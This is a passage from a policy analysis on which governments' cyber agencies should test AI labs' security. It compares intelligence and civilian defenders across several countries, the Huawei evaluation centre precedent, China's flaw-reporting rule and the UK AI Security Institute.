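A lab would therefore have to put its own conflict rule in the testing agreement. The rule could bar anyone who negotiates or manages the lab's contracts from writing, editing or seeing a draft of the security report. The lab could also ask the agency to finish the report before any contract renewal begins, or to use testers from an office that doesn't use the lab's models. The first condition is the easiest to check, because the lab knows who has been negotiating with it. It would have kept Michael from writing an assessment of Anthropic, but because it covers only test reports, it wouldn't stop an official from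 writing a separate memo.

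## Does separating defensive cyber agencies from spy agencies remove the conflict?

An assessor that collected no intelligence would have little reason of its own to hoard a lab's zero-days or read its customers' messages. Some governments therefore keep their cyber defenders separate from their spies, while others put both in one agency. Separation reduces those two conflicts but does much less about political pressure on the assessor. A separate agency also has to ask the spies for intelligence and sometimes for expertise.

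| Country | Main defensive body | Who it answers to | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), inside GCHQ | Foreign secretary | Intelligence Services Act 1994 |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, inside the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) | Defence minister | CSE Act of 2019 |
| Australia | Australian Cyber Security Centre, inside the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Defence minister | Intelligence Services Act 2001 |
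| New Zealand | National Cyber Security Centre, inside the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) | Minister for the GCSB | Intelligence and Security Act 2017 |
| Sweden | National Cybersecurity Centre, inside the signals agency FRA | The government, through the defence ministry | Government decisions since 2023 |
| France | National cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) | Prime minister | Decree of July 2009 |
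| Germany | Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | Interior minister | BSI Act, first passed in 1990 |

Denmark splits defensive cyber work between a civilian agency and its foreign intelligence service. The United States has a civilian agency, CISA, and other defenders inside the NSA.

### Defenders inside the signals agency

Britain opened the NCSC inside GCHQ in 2016. One reason, according to *Analyse af forankringen af CFCS' virksomhedsrettede indsats* (2023), a study by Denmark's defence ministry, was that GCHQ had shared information with other departments slowly and reluctantly because it wasn't sure what they would do with it. Defenders who work for GCHQ don't have that problem. To win over companies, the government gave the centre its own building, which visitors can enter without a security clearance. Under the Industry 100 scheme, approved companies can also place their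 own employees there.

The law doesn't separate the NCSC from the rest of GCHQ the way its building does. The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets a British intelligence service use information it got in one of its jobs for any of the others. GCHQ's spies could therefore lawfully get a network map that a lab gave to the NCSC, unless the NCSC had promised otherwise. The NCSC does promise companies confidentiality, and that promise protects them more than the separate building does.

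The defenders' advice has also caused suspicion. GCHQ's earlier defensive arm, CESG, designed a standard for encrypting phone calls in which the network's operator holds a master secret that can unlock every call. Steven Murdoch of University College London drew attention to this in January 2016. GCHQ defended the design by saying that some organisations need to be able to check their own staff's calls. Some government departments do, but that would be a poor reason for a lab to adopt the standard.

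Canada's law is stricter. The CSE may not direct its activities at Canadians, and the minister can authorise its defenders to work inside a private company's network only if the owner requests it in writing. An independent commissioner, a retired judge, then reviews the authorisation. This process would give a lab a clear record of what it had agreed to. However, information still moves between the CSE's intelligence and cybersecurity sides, and Canada's intelligence review agency recommended that the CSE get fuller legal advice on whether this complied with privacy law. In the best-known lapse, which the government disclosed in 2016, the intelligence side gave foreign partners Canadians' communications data without properly hiding their identities.

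The Strategist's *The 2017 review of intelligence* describes Australia's ASD as having two roles, as a spy agency long housed in the defence department and as the national authority on information security. Its difficulties with companies have had as much to do with lawyers as with spying. In 2021 the ASD's director told a parliamentary committee about a well-known company that brought in its lawyers after an attack. Two weeks later the agency could still offer only generic advice, and within three months the company was infected again. In 2024 Parliament responded with a law that limits what regulators can do with information that companies volunteer to the ASD. A company afraid of fines and lawsuits would have been just as cautious with a civilian agency.

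In 2023 New Zealand moved CERT NZ, a civilian agency that took reports of cyber incidents, from the business ministry into the GCSB, the country's signals intelligence agency, so that people would have one place to go. A 2013 official review had found that the GCSB might have unlawfully spied on 88 people.

### Defenders outside it

ANSSI works for the prime minister, through an office that coordinates defence and security policy, while France's foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, answers to the defence minister. An ANSSI official who finds a zero-day therefore has no colleagues in the same agency who want to keep it secret for spying. ANSSI still meets with the intelligence services and the military's cyber command in a coordination centre for cyber crises. French law also lets state defenders hack into the machines an attack is coming from, on terms the prime minister sets, so a defensive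 agency can do some hacking even when it is separate from the spy agencies.

ANSSI also vets private testing firms, and operators of vital services can meet their inspection duties by hiring one. This arrangement would suit an AI lab well because the state sets the standard and checks the tester, but the detailed findings can stay with the company and the firm it hired.

Germany's BSI, the federal cybersecurity agency, grew out of a cipher office that belonged to the BND, the foreign intelligence service that co-owned Crypto AG with the CIA. Parliament made the BSI a separate office under the interior ministry, starting in 1991. But the interior minister is also in charge of the domestic intelligence service and the federal police, both of which want ways into suspects' phones. The BSI Act also requires the BSI to support the police and the intelligence services in some of their work.

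In 2015 the news site Netzpolitik published internal documents showing that the BSI had helped write surveillance software for the federal police while publicly playing down its involvement. The BSI had no spying mission, but it answered to a minister who had a use for spyware.

Two episodes in 2022 raised concerns about political influence over the BSI. In March, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the BSI warned Germans against antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. German courts let the warning stand. Journalists later obtained papers showing how closely the BSI had worked with the interior ministry, and an expert who read them thought it had reached its conclusion before looking for technical reasons. In October, the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, removed the BSI's president, Arne Schönbohm, after a television satirist accused him of being too close to an association with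 Russian links. The ministry later found no grounds for disciplinary action. The coalition then in government had promised to make the BSI more independent but collapsed in 2024 without doing so.

The BSI's warning about Kaspersky may well have been right. But it resembles the Pentagon's label for Anthropic more than anything a spy agency would do, because the people who wrote it answered to a minister with an interest in the conclusion. A lab that feared a biased report would gain little from dealing with the BSI instead of an intelligence agency.

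### The 2013 proposal and the 2016 merger

After the Snowden leaks, President Obama appointed five outside experts to review American surveillance. In December 2013 they recommended making the NSA's defensive side, the Information Assurance Directorate, a separate agency in the Defense Department that would report to the defence secretary's cyber policy staff (White House, 2013). The group worried that when the NSA's hackers found a way into a system, the people who wanted to use it and the people who ought to close it worked for the same organisation. It also recommended that the NSA director no longer run Cyber Command and that civilians be eligible for the director's job.

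Even this separation would have been modest, since the defence secretary would still have been in charge of both agencies. A few days before it published the report, the White House announced that it would keep the joint command, and the separate agency never came about.

In February 2016 the NSA took the opposite approach with NSA21, a plan to merge its spying and defensive directorates into a single Directorate of Operations. The agency expected the merger to take two years (Volz 2016). Its director, Admiral Michael Rogers, had complained about the "walls of granite" between the two sides (Fortune 2016). Adam Schiff, then a Democratic congressman from California, supported the idea, saying that in cyber matters the line between collecting intelligence and protecting one's own information was "virtually nonexistent".

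Schiff was right that whoever studies how to break into a firewall learns how to defend it. But that knowledge also creates the conflict, because someone has to decide whether to put attack or defense first. Under the merger, colleagues in one directorate would make more of those decisions before anyone outside heard about them.

emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President's Review Group Recommendation* (2016) objected that the NSA's decision to merge its offensive and defensive work would shape American cybersecurity for years, and that only the intelligence committees would review it, mostly in secret. Snowden joked that an agency that treats defence as an afterthought is a "National Spying Agency". CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense* describes a new Engagement and Policy directorate that would act as the agency's "front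 door". A company that contacted the directorate would have had no easy way to tell which side of the agency would read what it shared.

### The Cybersecurity Directorate and the joint command

Within three years the NSA had decided that its defenders needed to be more visible. Defense Daily's *NSA Standing Up New Cybersecurity Directorate* reports that Anne Neuberger, previously the agency's first chief risk officer, would lead the new unit from 1 October 2019. The unit was public-facing and had a clear list of clients, beginning with the defence industry. According to PubKGroup's *NSA Activates Cybersecurity Directorate to Protect Weapons, Industrial Base*, its purpose was to bring the foreign intelligence and cyber-defence missions together, so it did not restore the earlier separation between them.

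Matishak reports that by 2026 current and former officials regarded the 2016 merger as a failure, complaining of bureaucratic confusion. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether the merger made the NSA keep more flaws secret or tell companies less, which is what a lab would want to know.

The latest attempt is General Rudd's new mission centres, which will probably separate the defenders from the hackers, so the agency may look a little more as it did before 2016. All five centres are due to be fully working by January 2027. Two of the officials said Rudd and his deputy know that such fast change will "break things". Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*, reports that former director Paul Nakasone thinks the result will depend on how well the agency carries out the plan, at a time when many of its staff are nearing retirement.

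Staff also move between the two sides. The Record's *NSA selects new leads for key cybersecurity posts* reports that David Imbordino became chief of the Cybersecurity Directorate, with Holly Baroody as his deputy. Baroody had been a top civilian at Cyber Command and then one of the NSA's senior officials in Britain. That background prepares her well to defend networks. It also shows why the NSA would find it awkward to accept a lab's condition that testers stay out of later operations, since experience on both sides helps people get promoted.

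The NSA's director has also commanded Cyber Command since it began work in 2010. A 2016 law bars the Pentagon from splitting the two posts until the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff certify that this would not weaken Cyber Command. The Senate confirmed Rudd for both posts in March 2026 (Axios, *Lt. Gen. Joshua Rudd confirmed as new leader of NSA, Cyber Command*, 2026). Matishak found it unclear how the new centres would change relations between the two organisations, which share a campus in Maryland.

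Giving the NSA and Cyber Command separate leaders would only partly resolve the conflict for a lab. The lab's assessment results would no longer go to an officer who needs flaws for military attacks, but the NSA would still need flaws for spying and would still want the labs' models. The 2013 group's other proposal, moving the NSA's defenders out of the agency, would have done more.

### Denmark moves its defenders out

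Denmark founded its Centre for Cybersecurity in December 2012 inside the Defence Intelligence Service (FE). In 2014, while the Danish parliament, Folketinget, was preparing a law on the centre, the business association Dansk Erhverv pointed to built-in difficulties in having an intelligence service protect civilian infrastructure, according to a summary published by parliament.

FE could give the centre any intelligence that mattered for cybersecurity, but the centre could pass data from companies' networks back to FE only in special cases, through an approval procedure. This design was sensible but had weak legal backing. Institut for Menneskerettigheder (2019), Denmark's human rights institute, complained that only guidance from the defence ministry separated the centre's data from the spies, and the ministry could presumably rewrite that guidance.

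The defence ministry's study also gathered companies' views through business associations. Several companies were reluctant to share data with an intelligence service. Some wouldn't connect to the centre's sensor network because they didn't know how the centre used the data and didn't expect much benefit. Telecoms companies worried that the centre could both advise and punish them. Most companies still wanted the centre's work to start from intelligence. One association attributed the trouble to the centre's secretive culture, not to its place inside FE.

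FE argued that no other agency would get the same access to its intelligence, partly because foreign partners trusted it not to pass their secrets to other departments. FE had an interest in keeping the centre, which is a reason for some skepticism, but the point about partners is plausible. The ministry also doubted that a move would change much at first, because most of the staff would move too, taking FE's habits with them, and the rules on secret documents would stay the same.

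The study made no recommendation, but in August 2024 the government moved most of the centre to a new ministry. In *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 3*, a written answer to a member of parliament, the minister says that a civilian agency took over advice, standards and the supervision of telecoms companies, and that FE kept the network security service, which ran the sensors, and the rest of the operational defence (Pedersen, 2025).

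The separation therefore divides cyber defence, and testing a lab's security would fall on FE's side, where the conflict remains. Breaking into a company's network to find its weaknesses is much closer to the work FE kept than to writing standards.

In August 2025 FE shut down the sensor network after an internal analysis found a security risk, which the service would not describe. According to DK Havenergi (2025), FE had found no sign that anyone had broken into the sensors or its customers' networks. In *Spørgsmål nr. S 1333*, the defence minister, Poulsen (2025), passed on FE's view that the sensors had been a limited part of its customers' defences. FE deserves some credit for closing its own system before any known breach. But sensors that an intelligence service had installed to protect companies' networks had become a possible danger to those networks, and the companies had to take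 FE's word for how serious the danger was.

### Sweden moves its defenders in

Sweden did the opposite about two months after Denmark's decision, moving its National Cybersecurity Centre into FRA, the signals intelligence agency, on 1 November 2024. A government inquiry had found the country's cybersecurity work scattered across several authorities. According to The Record, it recommended that FRA own the centre, with the other six authorities still taking part. On 1 July 2026 FRA also took over the civil defence agency's cyber work, including the national incident response team, Nordic Defence Sector reports. The staff moved too, and FRA said that companies and councils would get the same support as before.

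The government has since made the centre responsible for coordinating work on cyber threats that use AI. The centre is also the official contact point for companies that develop advanced AI models, according to Nordic Defence Sector. A Swedish lab that wants help protecting its models will therefore deal with a signals intelligence agency. The centre had to report to the government on the assignment by 13 November 2026, but only orally, so outsiders may not learn much from the report.

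### What the evidence can settle

Sweden and Denmark are probably the closest thing to a natural experiment on this question. They are neighbours with similar economies and laws, and they moved their cyber defence agencies in opposite directions in the same autumn. A researcher could compare how readily companies reported attacks before and after the moves, but neither government appears to have published such a comparison. New European Union rules would also distort a simple comparison. The NIS2 directive requires companies in important sectors to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident. Denmark put it into law in July 2025 and Sweden in January 2026, so reports should have risen in both countries whether or not companies trusted the agency.

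Counting reports would also miss what a lab cares about, because a company can meet a legal duty to report with a few lines on a form, without sharing its network map. A better measure would be how many companies volunteer for tests, or how much they let the testers see, but no country seems to publish either. New Zealand's figures have a further problem, because many reports come from ordinary people who received scam messages.

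The United States reported disclosing 39 flaws in one year, but France and Germany have published no equivalent count, so nobody can check whether a separate agency tells vendors more. It probably does, since ANSSI and the BSI have little use for a secret flaw. But French and German spy agencies also find flaws, and separating out the defenders doesn't make the spy agencies report theirs.

Audits have found problems in both separate and combined agencies, but they can't show which design produces more of them. The Danish centre told the defence ministry that it had never broken the rules on passing data to FE, but this is the centre's own account. The German papers came out through journalists, so an agency with no known problems may just not have had a leak. The evidence doesn't settle which design is safer for companies.

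The American record shows that formally separating the agencies isn't enough. NIST does no spying and has always been in a different department from the NSA, but it still published Dual_EC_DRBG because nobody on its staff could properly check the NSA's mathematics. A civilian body that tested labs' security with its best hackers on loan from the NSA would depend on the NSA's expertise in much the same way.

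Separating the agencies matters little for a lab that still has weak passwords, but it is a much greater loss for one that wants to know whether it could keep out a particular Chinese hacking group. The better-defended lab also has the most reason to worry about what a spy agency would do with a rare flaw.

### Walls, seconded staff and inspectors

Some designs try to limit the conflict without losing the intelligence. Denmark's old rule is a good model for an internal wall because it let warnings reach the defenders but mostly kept companies' data from going back to the spies. An American version would let the NSA's testers read whatever its spies knew about attacks on labs, but bar the spies from seeing a lab's network map, staff files and logs. Congress would have to put this in a statute to make it last.

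Separation is most effective at preventing an agency from collecting intelligence on a lab's staff and customers or gaining access to its model weights. It is less effective for zero-days, because the vulnerabilities equities process could still pass them to the spy agency.

Intelligence officers can be seconded to a civilian team, as in CAISI's testing group, but a lab might do better to second its own staff to the agency. Britain's Industry 100 works this way, and Denmark's centre ran a forum where cleared representatives of important companies and business associations regularly heard secret briefings. A lab employee with a clearance could learn which foreign service was interested in the lab without anyone from the agency having access to the lab's network. The employee might not be allowed to tell the engineers why they should replace a particular server, but could still insist that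 they replace it.

An outside inspector is the best safeguard against testers withholding flaws from a lab, because an inspector with access to both the testers' raw notes and the report sent to the lab could compare them. France's cyber defense agency, ANSSI, is separate from the country's spy agencies, but the telecoms regulator still oversees the probes ANSSI places on operators' networks. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner can review GCHQ's decisions about whether to disclose flaws. In the United States, the natural candidates would be the NSA's inspector general and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has lost its quorum.

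Denmark's split shows how a government can lose oversight by accident. Tilsynet med Efterretningstjenesterne, an independent body, used to inspect the whole cyber centre, and its report for 2022 had a separate section on data passed between the centre and FE. Its *Redegørelse 2025* reports that after the split it still checked how FE handles data under the centre's law but no longer checked the civilian agency. A Danish company may have felt safer once its files left the spy service, but it also lost the inspectors who used to check how the centre handled them.

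## Which state should assess a multinational or foreign-owned lab?

Google DeepMind does much of its research in London but belongs to an American company, so it isn't obvious which state's agencies share its interests. Testers from another state may work for a service that spies on the lab's home country, and the home government may treat the test as espionage or an illegal export.

### What changes when the testers are foreign

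A foreign agency usually has a stronger motive than a domestic one to copy a lab's weights during a test, because it has fewer other ways to get the models. The NSA can ask an American lab for its models or buy access to them, and the president has some power to compel a sale. A foreign agency would also have less to lose by planting a weakness, because it wouldn't have to answer to the lab's government if Chinese hackers found the weakness.

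Surveillance law mostly protects a state's own people and companies, as the American rules on US persons do, so a foreign agency can often lawfully collect more on a lab's staff and customers than the lab's home agency can. It may also want to favour a rival lab. For example, a harsh French report on Google DeepMind could help the French company Mistral. The temptation to keep a zero-day secret depends least on which state does the assessment, since a flaw in a popular firewall is useful to any spy agency. But a foreign agency might also hide a bug in the lab's own code, which the home agency would have little reason to do.

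A foreign assessor is safer in one respect, because it has less power to punish the lab. GCHQ can't cancel a lab's Pentagon contracts or send it an American export-control letter.

The lab's home government may object to a foreign assessment even if the lab agrees to it. RUSI reports that the American export-control letter of June 2026 covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. A British tester who reached the real weights that month could have put Anthropic in breach of the order, even if the company had invited him. Testing with a dummy file would avoid this problem for the weights, but not for any training code the tester might read while trying to reach the file.

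### Britain's Huawei centre

The closest precedent comes from telecoms. Huawei, a Chinese equipment maker, became prominent in Britain in 2004 when it won work on BT's network upgrade. In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The centre's staff looked for vulnerabilities in the Huawei equipment that British phone and broadband companies used.

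The centre tested Huawei's products rather than the company's own network, and its purpose was to protect Britain, not Huawei. But it had to work out how to give an assessor full access to a company's secrets when the two governments didn't trust each other, and a foreign-owned lab would face the same problem.

Huawei owned and paid for its Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in the UK and employed the staff. In 2013 Parliament's intelligence committee recommended that the staff work for GCHQ instead. The UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) rejected this, arguing that Huawei employees could see all the company's equipment and code and talk to its engineers, while outsiders would be restricted by Huawei's nondisclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers. Taxpayers might also be liable if GCHQ came between Huawei and its customers. The review admitted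 that the arrangement appeared to create conflicts of interest, but judged it the best way to keep complete access.

Even so, GCHQ had a lot of control. Staff needed the same clearance as intelligence officers, so GCHQ could block appointments through vetting. After the review, it also led the hiring of senior staff. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*, the centre's managing director had spent 40 years at GCHQ before joining Huawei.

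GCHQ's head of cyber security chaired the oversight board, which began work in 2014, and a Huawei executive was his deputy. Most members came from the government, but BT and Vodafone each had a seat, and two more Huawei managers sat on the board, including the centre's managing director. Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre could work without interference from Huawei's headquarters, but did not check for pressure from GCHQ.

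Huawei had some reason to worry about the intelligence agencies. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from documents Snowden leaked, that the NSA had broken into Huawei's headquarters network. GCHQ works closely with the NSA. There is no public evidence that the centre's findings helped the NSA, but a lab in Huawei's position would have no way to check.

From 2012 the centre reported each flaw to GCHQ's cyber defenders, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. An AI lab could ask for simultaneous reporting too, but the British version had an exception. For a flaw of "national significance", the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details while British operators protected themselves. It did so in 2019, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020*. The delay was defensive, but it meant that a body under GCHQ's supervision temporarily knew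 more about a serious flaw than the company that had to fix it. Huawei's customers in other countries may have been exposed for longer as a result.

### What the Huawei centre found

The board published seven annual reports between 2015 and 2021.

| Report | Verdict | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | Good technical work; no major concerns about independence |
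| 2016 | Risks sufficiently mitigated | The audit found only low-priority problems |
| 2017 | Risks sufficiently mitigated | The centre had met its obligations |
| 2018 | "Only limited assurance" | Inspectors could not match Huawei's source code to the software in use |
| 2019 | Only limited assurance | "No material progress" on the 2018 problems, and further significant ones |
| 2020 | Only limited assurance | Critical flaws in broadband equipment; limited progress |
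| 2021 | "No overall improvement" in software quality | Huawei had fixed the individual flaws that the centre reported |

The 2018 verdict depended on the build process, which turns source code into a working program. Building the same code twice should give the same file, and for most of Huawei's products it didn't. The centre's staff could read the code but couldn't prove that British networks were running it. The *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* report of 2017 had already described this problem, according to the board's *Annual Report 2018*, but still gave a favourable overall verdict. Anyone reviewing an AI lab's code would likewise have to check that the lab's servers run that code.

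The early verdicts suited the government, which called Huawei "a valued investor and employer". The later ones are more convincing because the board published detailed technical evidence for them. GCHQ's defensive staff could easily have blamed the defects on interference by the Chinese state, but in the 2020 report they said they didn't believe this was the cause and blamed poor engineering. This is fairly good evidence that a signals intelligence agency can judge a company from a rival state honestly, at least when it has to publish its reasons.

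Ernst & Young found no serious problems in any of its audits, but Huawei could still hinder testing. In its *Annual Report 2021*, the board complained that a contractual matter had limited GCHQ's choice of which products to test. Huawei was also late in delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre requested in 2020.

### The 2020 decision to remove Huawei

In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the 5G access network, which connects phones to masts. In July it reversed the decision, banning operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and requiring them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

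The centre's findings don't seem to have determined the UK's decision to remove Huawei. According to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, the reason was new American sanctions that stopped Huawei from using chips built with American technology. GCHQ's cyber defenders concluded that they could no longer guarantee the security of its future equipment. Segal, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, also mentions American pressure, the pandemic and China's crackdown in Hong Kong. The oversight board had no input into the decision.

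US sanctions also disrupted the centre itself, making it harder to carry out the assessment that Britain and Huawei had agreed on. In 2019 the United States put Huawei's British company, which included the centre, on its trade blacklist, and the centre had trouble getting some testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a new company that wasn't on the list.

Huawei paid for its UK security evaluation centre for ten years and let GCHQ-vetted staff examine its source code, and still lost the British 5G market. A foreign-owned lab that accepts similar terms may get useful security advice, but it shouldn't expect those terms to protect it from a dispute between governments.

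### China's 48-hour rule

China requires companies to tell the state about the flaws they find. Under a regulation that took effect in September 2021, companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products, or in products they use, to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Researchers also can't publish a flaw before a fix exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, traced where the reports go:

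1. The company enters the flaw in the industry ministry's database.
2. The ministry must pass it to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, the national centre that responds to cyber attacks.
3. CNCERT/CC shares flaws with partner organisations through its own database. One partner is the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

The evidence that the security ministry can get the reports is therefore strong, but there is less direct evidence that its hackers use them. In 2017 the firm Recorded Future found that the ministry had probably delayed publishing serious flaws reported to a separate database it runs, so that its hackers could use them. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days, and thought the new rule was a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little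 to establish a trend. They also found that CNCERT/CC's public database listed only ten flaws in industrial control systems in 2022, compared with a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020, so vendors may not be hearing about flaws that the state knows about.

A Chinese lab that hired a Chinese testing firm probably couldn't keep the state from learning about a zero-day found during the test. A Western lab with a business in China could have the same problem there. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft cut back the early warnings it gives firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, after investigating whether a leak had led to attacks on its SharePoint software. American law has no equivalent general duty. A lab should ask even a private tester whether any government can demand the tester's findings.

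### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain also has a civilian body, the AI Security Institute, that tests models from other countries. Founded in November 2023, it belongs to the science ministry and collects no intelligence. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on the labs' goodwill.

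That goodwill is limited, as is Washington's. On 9 September 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time. Later that month, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House asked American developers to let the US government review new models before the institute did, "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

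Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) relays a Politico report that the companies didn't object. It also says that Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Mythos 5.1 after the request. But Jones had reported the missing test two weeks before the request became public, so either Anthropic had its own reasons for the restriction or officials had asked privately beforehand.

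The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the administration had reversed its position by 11 October and developers could again share models with the institute before release. The dispute lasted only a few weeks, but it arose even though the institute belongs to a close ally, does no spying and was asking to test models rather than networks. A GCHQ team that wanted to break into OpenAI's systems would probably meet much stronger resistance in Washington.

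The AI Security Institute could not easily take on that work. It describes its role as monitoring AI development, evaluating the risks of AI and improving safeguards, none of which requires testers who can get into a lab's buildings or network.

### Four labs compared

No lab with a foreign owner or headquarters outside the United States appears to have said publicly whether it would let an intelligence agency test its defences. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, signed in December 2025, gives the civilian institute priority technical access to Google DeepMind's frontier models. Google DeepMind (2025) says the partnership includes sharing proprietary models, data and ideas. We can't infer much from this about whether it would welcome GCHQ. RUSI reports that labs are reluctant to give access to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator,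 so labs don't always trust an assessor that is civilian and foreign.

The table shows the most serious conflicts for each possible assessor. These are inferences, since no such test is public.

| Lab | State of incorporation | State holding the weights | Parent's or investors' state | Joint team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Britain: keeping a flaw; collecting intelligence on Google's customers | Possibly several states: wanting the weights | United States: wanting the weights; collecting intelligence on British staff | Britain tests the London offices, and an American team tests Google's systems |
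| Mistral | France: favouring a national supplier | Probably France, so the same | None | France and Germany: less favouritism |
| US lab with large foreign investors | United States: keeping a flaw; wanting the weights; favouring or punishing a supplier | Usually the United States; a foreign host may want the weights | Investors' state: wanting the weights; collecting intelligence on customers | Should exclude the investors' state |
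| US lab with many foreign staff | United States: collecting intelligence on foreign staff | United States, so the same | United States, so the same | Allies vet their own citizens, but may try to recruit them |

**Google DeepMind.** A British team could test the London offices and vet British staff better than the NSA could. But DeepMind relies on its parent's infrastructure, so a full test could reach systems that also hold the email of people all over the world. Any spy agency, including the NSA, would find those systems much more tempting than a small lab's network, and DeepMind's British company isn't a US person. Google hasn't published where it keeps the weights. If a third country held a copy, it would have a reason to inspect the data centre but would learn little about the company. Britain should probably test the buildings and staff in London, and a private or civilian American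 team should test Google's systems.

Mistral, a French company, publishes the weights of some of its models, so it mainly has to protect its unpublished models, its customers' data and its code. ANSSI, France's cyber-defence agency, is the natural assessor because it does no spying. But the French government wants a strong national AI company, so its officials might go easy on Mistral. Adding ANSSI's German counterpart, the BSI, would help, since German officials have less interest in protecting a French company's reputation.

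The NSA would be a poor choice to assess Mistral, because Mistral attracts European customers who don't want to depend on American companies. A French law from 1968 also bars companies from giving foreign authorities technical information that could harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests, so Mistral might need the French government's approval before an American agency could start an assessment.

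**A lab with large foreign investors.** OpenAI's investors include SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi. Buying shares doesn't give an investor's government any right to test the lab, and allowing such tests would be unwise because they would give that government access beyond what the investment includes. The more likely problem is that an investor with a board seat asks to read the security report. The lab could limit the full report to a few security staff and show the board a summary. It could also copy the Huawei centre's annual audit, which checked whether the centre could hire staff, spend its budget and report its findings without the owner's interference.

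Ownership matters less than where the weights are stored. If the lab keeps a copy in a data centre in the investor's country, the authorities there can enter the building and put pressure on the staff. The lab would then want someone from outside that country to test the site.

An American assessor is the obvious choice when the company, the weights and the parent are all American, but it could cause problems for a lab with many foreign staff. If the NSA classified its findings, the lab's foreign engineers might be unable to read them. The lab would also lose some employees because of vetting. At the Huawei centre, many applicants dropped out of consideration because of the clearance rules. Three people it had hired in 2017 then failed vetting and had to leave, and the centre had only 38 staff a year later, according to the board's *Annual Report 2019*.

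Britain could vet its own citizens at an American lab much better than the NSA could, and send back only a yes or no on each person. But it would learn which Britons worked near the model weights, and its intelligence agencies could use that list to recruit sources. Vetting Chinese employees this way would be reckless, because the lab would be telling Beijing whom to put under pressure.

### Could allies share one assessment?

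A lab with offices in several countries won't want each government to send its own team, because each test would produce another network map and another group of people who know the lab's weaknesses. Sharing one full report wouldn't solve this, because every agency that received a copy could use it. The signals intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share much of what they collect, so a lab that lets one of them in should ask whether the others will see the results.

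Allies can share assessment methods more safely than lab files. In May 2026 Australia and Britain agreed to exchange information on AI risks and on best practices for testing AI systems, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The agreement is between their civilian AI institutes and concerns models, but a similar agreement on lab security could let every ally use the same requirements without seeing any lab's files.

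They could also share only the verdict. About 30 countries accept each other's certificates for security products under an arrangement called Common Criteria, but only for the less demanding levels of testing. The Huawei centre sometimes tested equipment for networks abroad, with GCHQ's agreement, to help the foreign government. Britain couldn't easily use foreign tests in return, because it had no evidence that Huawei sold the same software elsewhere. In 2019 the centre had to examine five versions of one 5G base station for four British operators.

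Assessing an AI lab's main network once for everybody would be easier, but the assessment would go out of date as the lab changed its systems. Each data centre abroad would also need its own inspection.

A government that relied on the NSA's verdict would also have to trust that the NSA had left nothing out. The NSA might be withholding a zero-day that it uses against that government. Repeating the test with GCHQ would be a weak check, because the two agencies may share flaws as well as intelligence. ANSSI would be a better second tester for an American lab, since it doesn't spy and France is outside the Five Eyes. After the September dispute over the British institute, the lab would be wise to ask the US government before inviting ANSSI.
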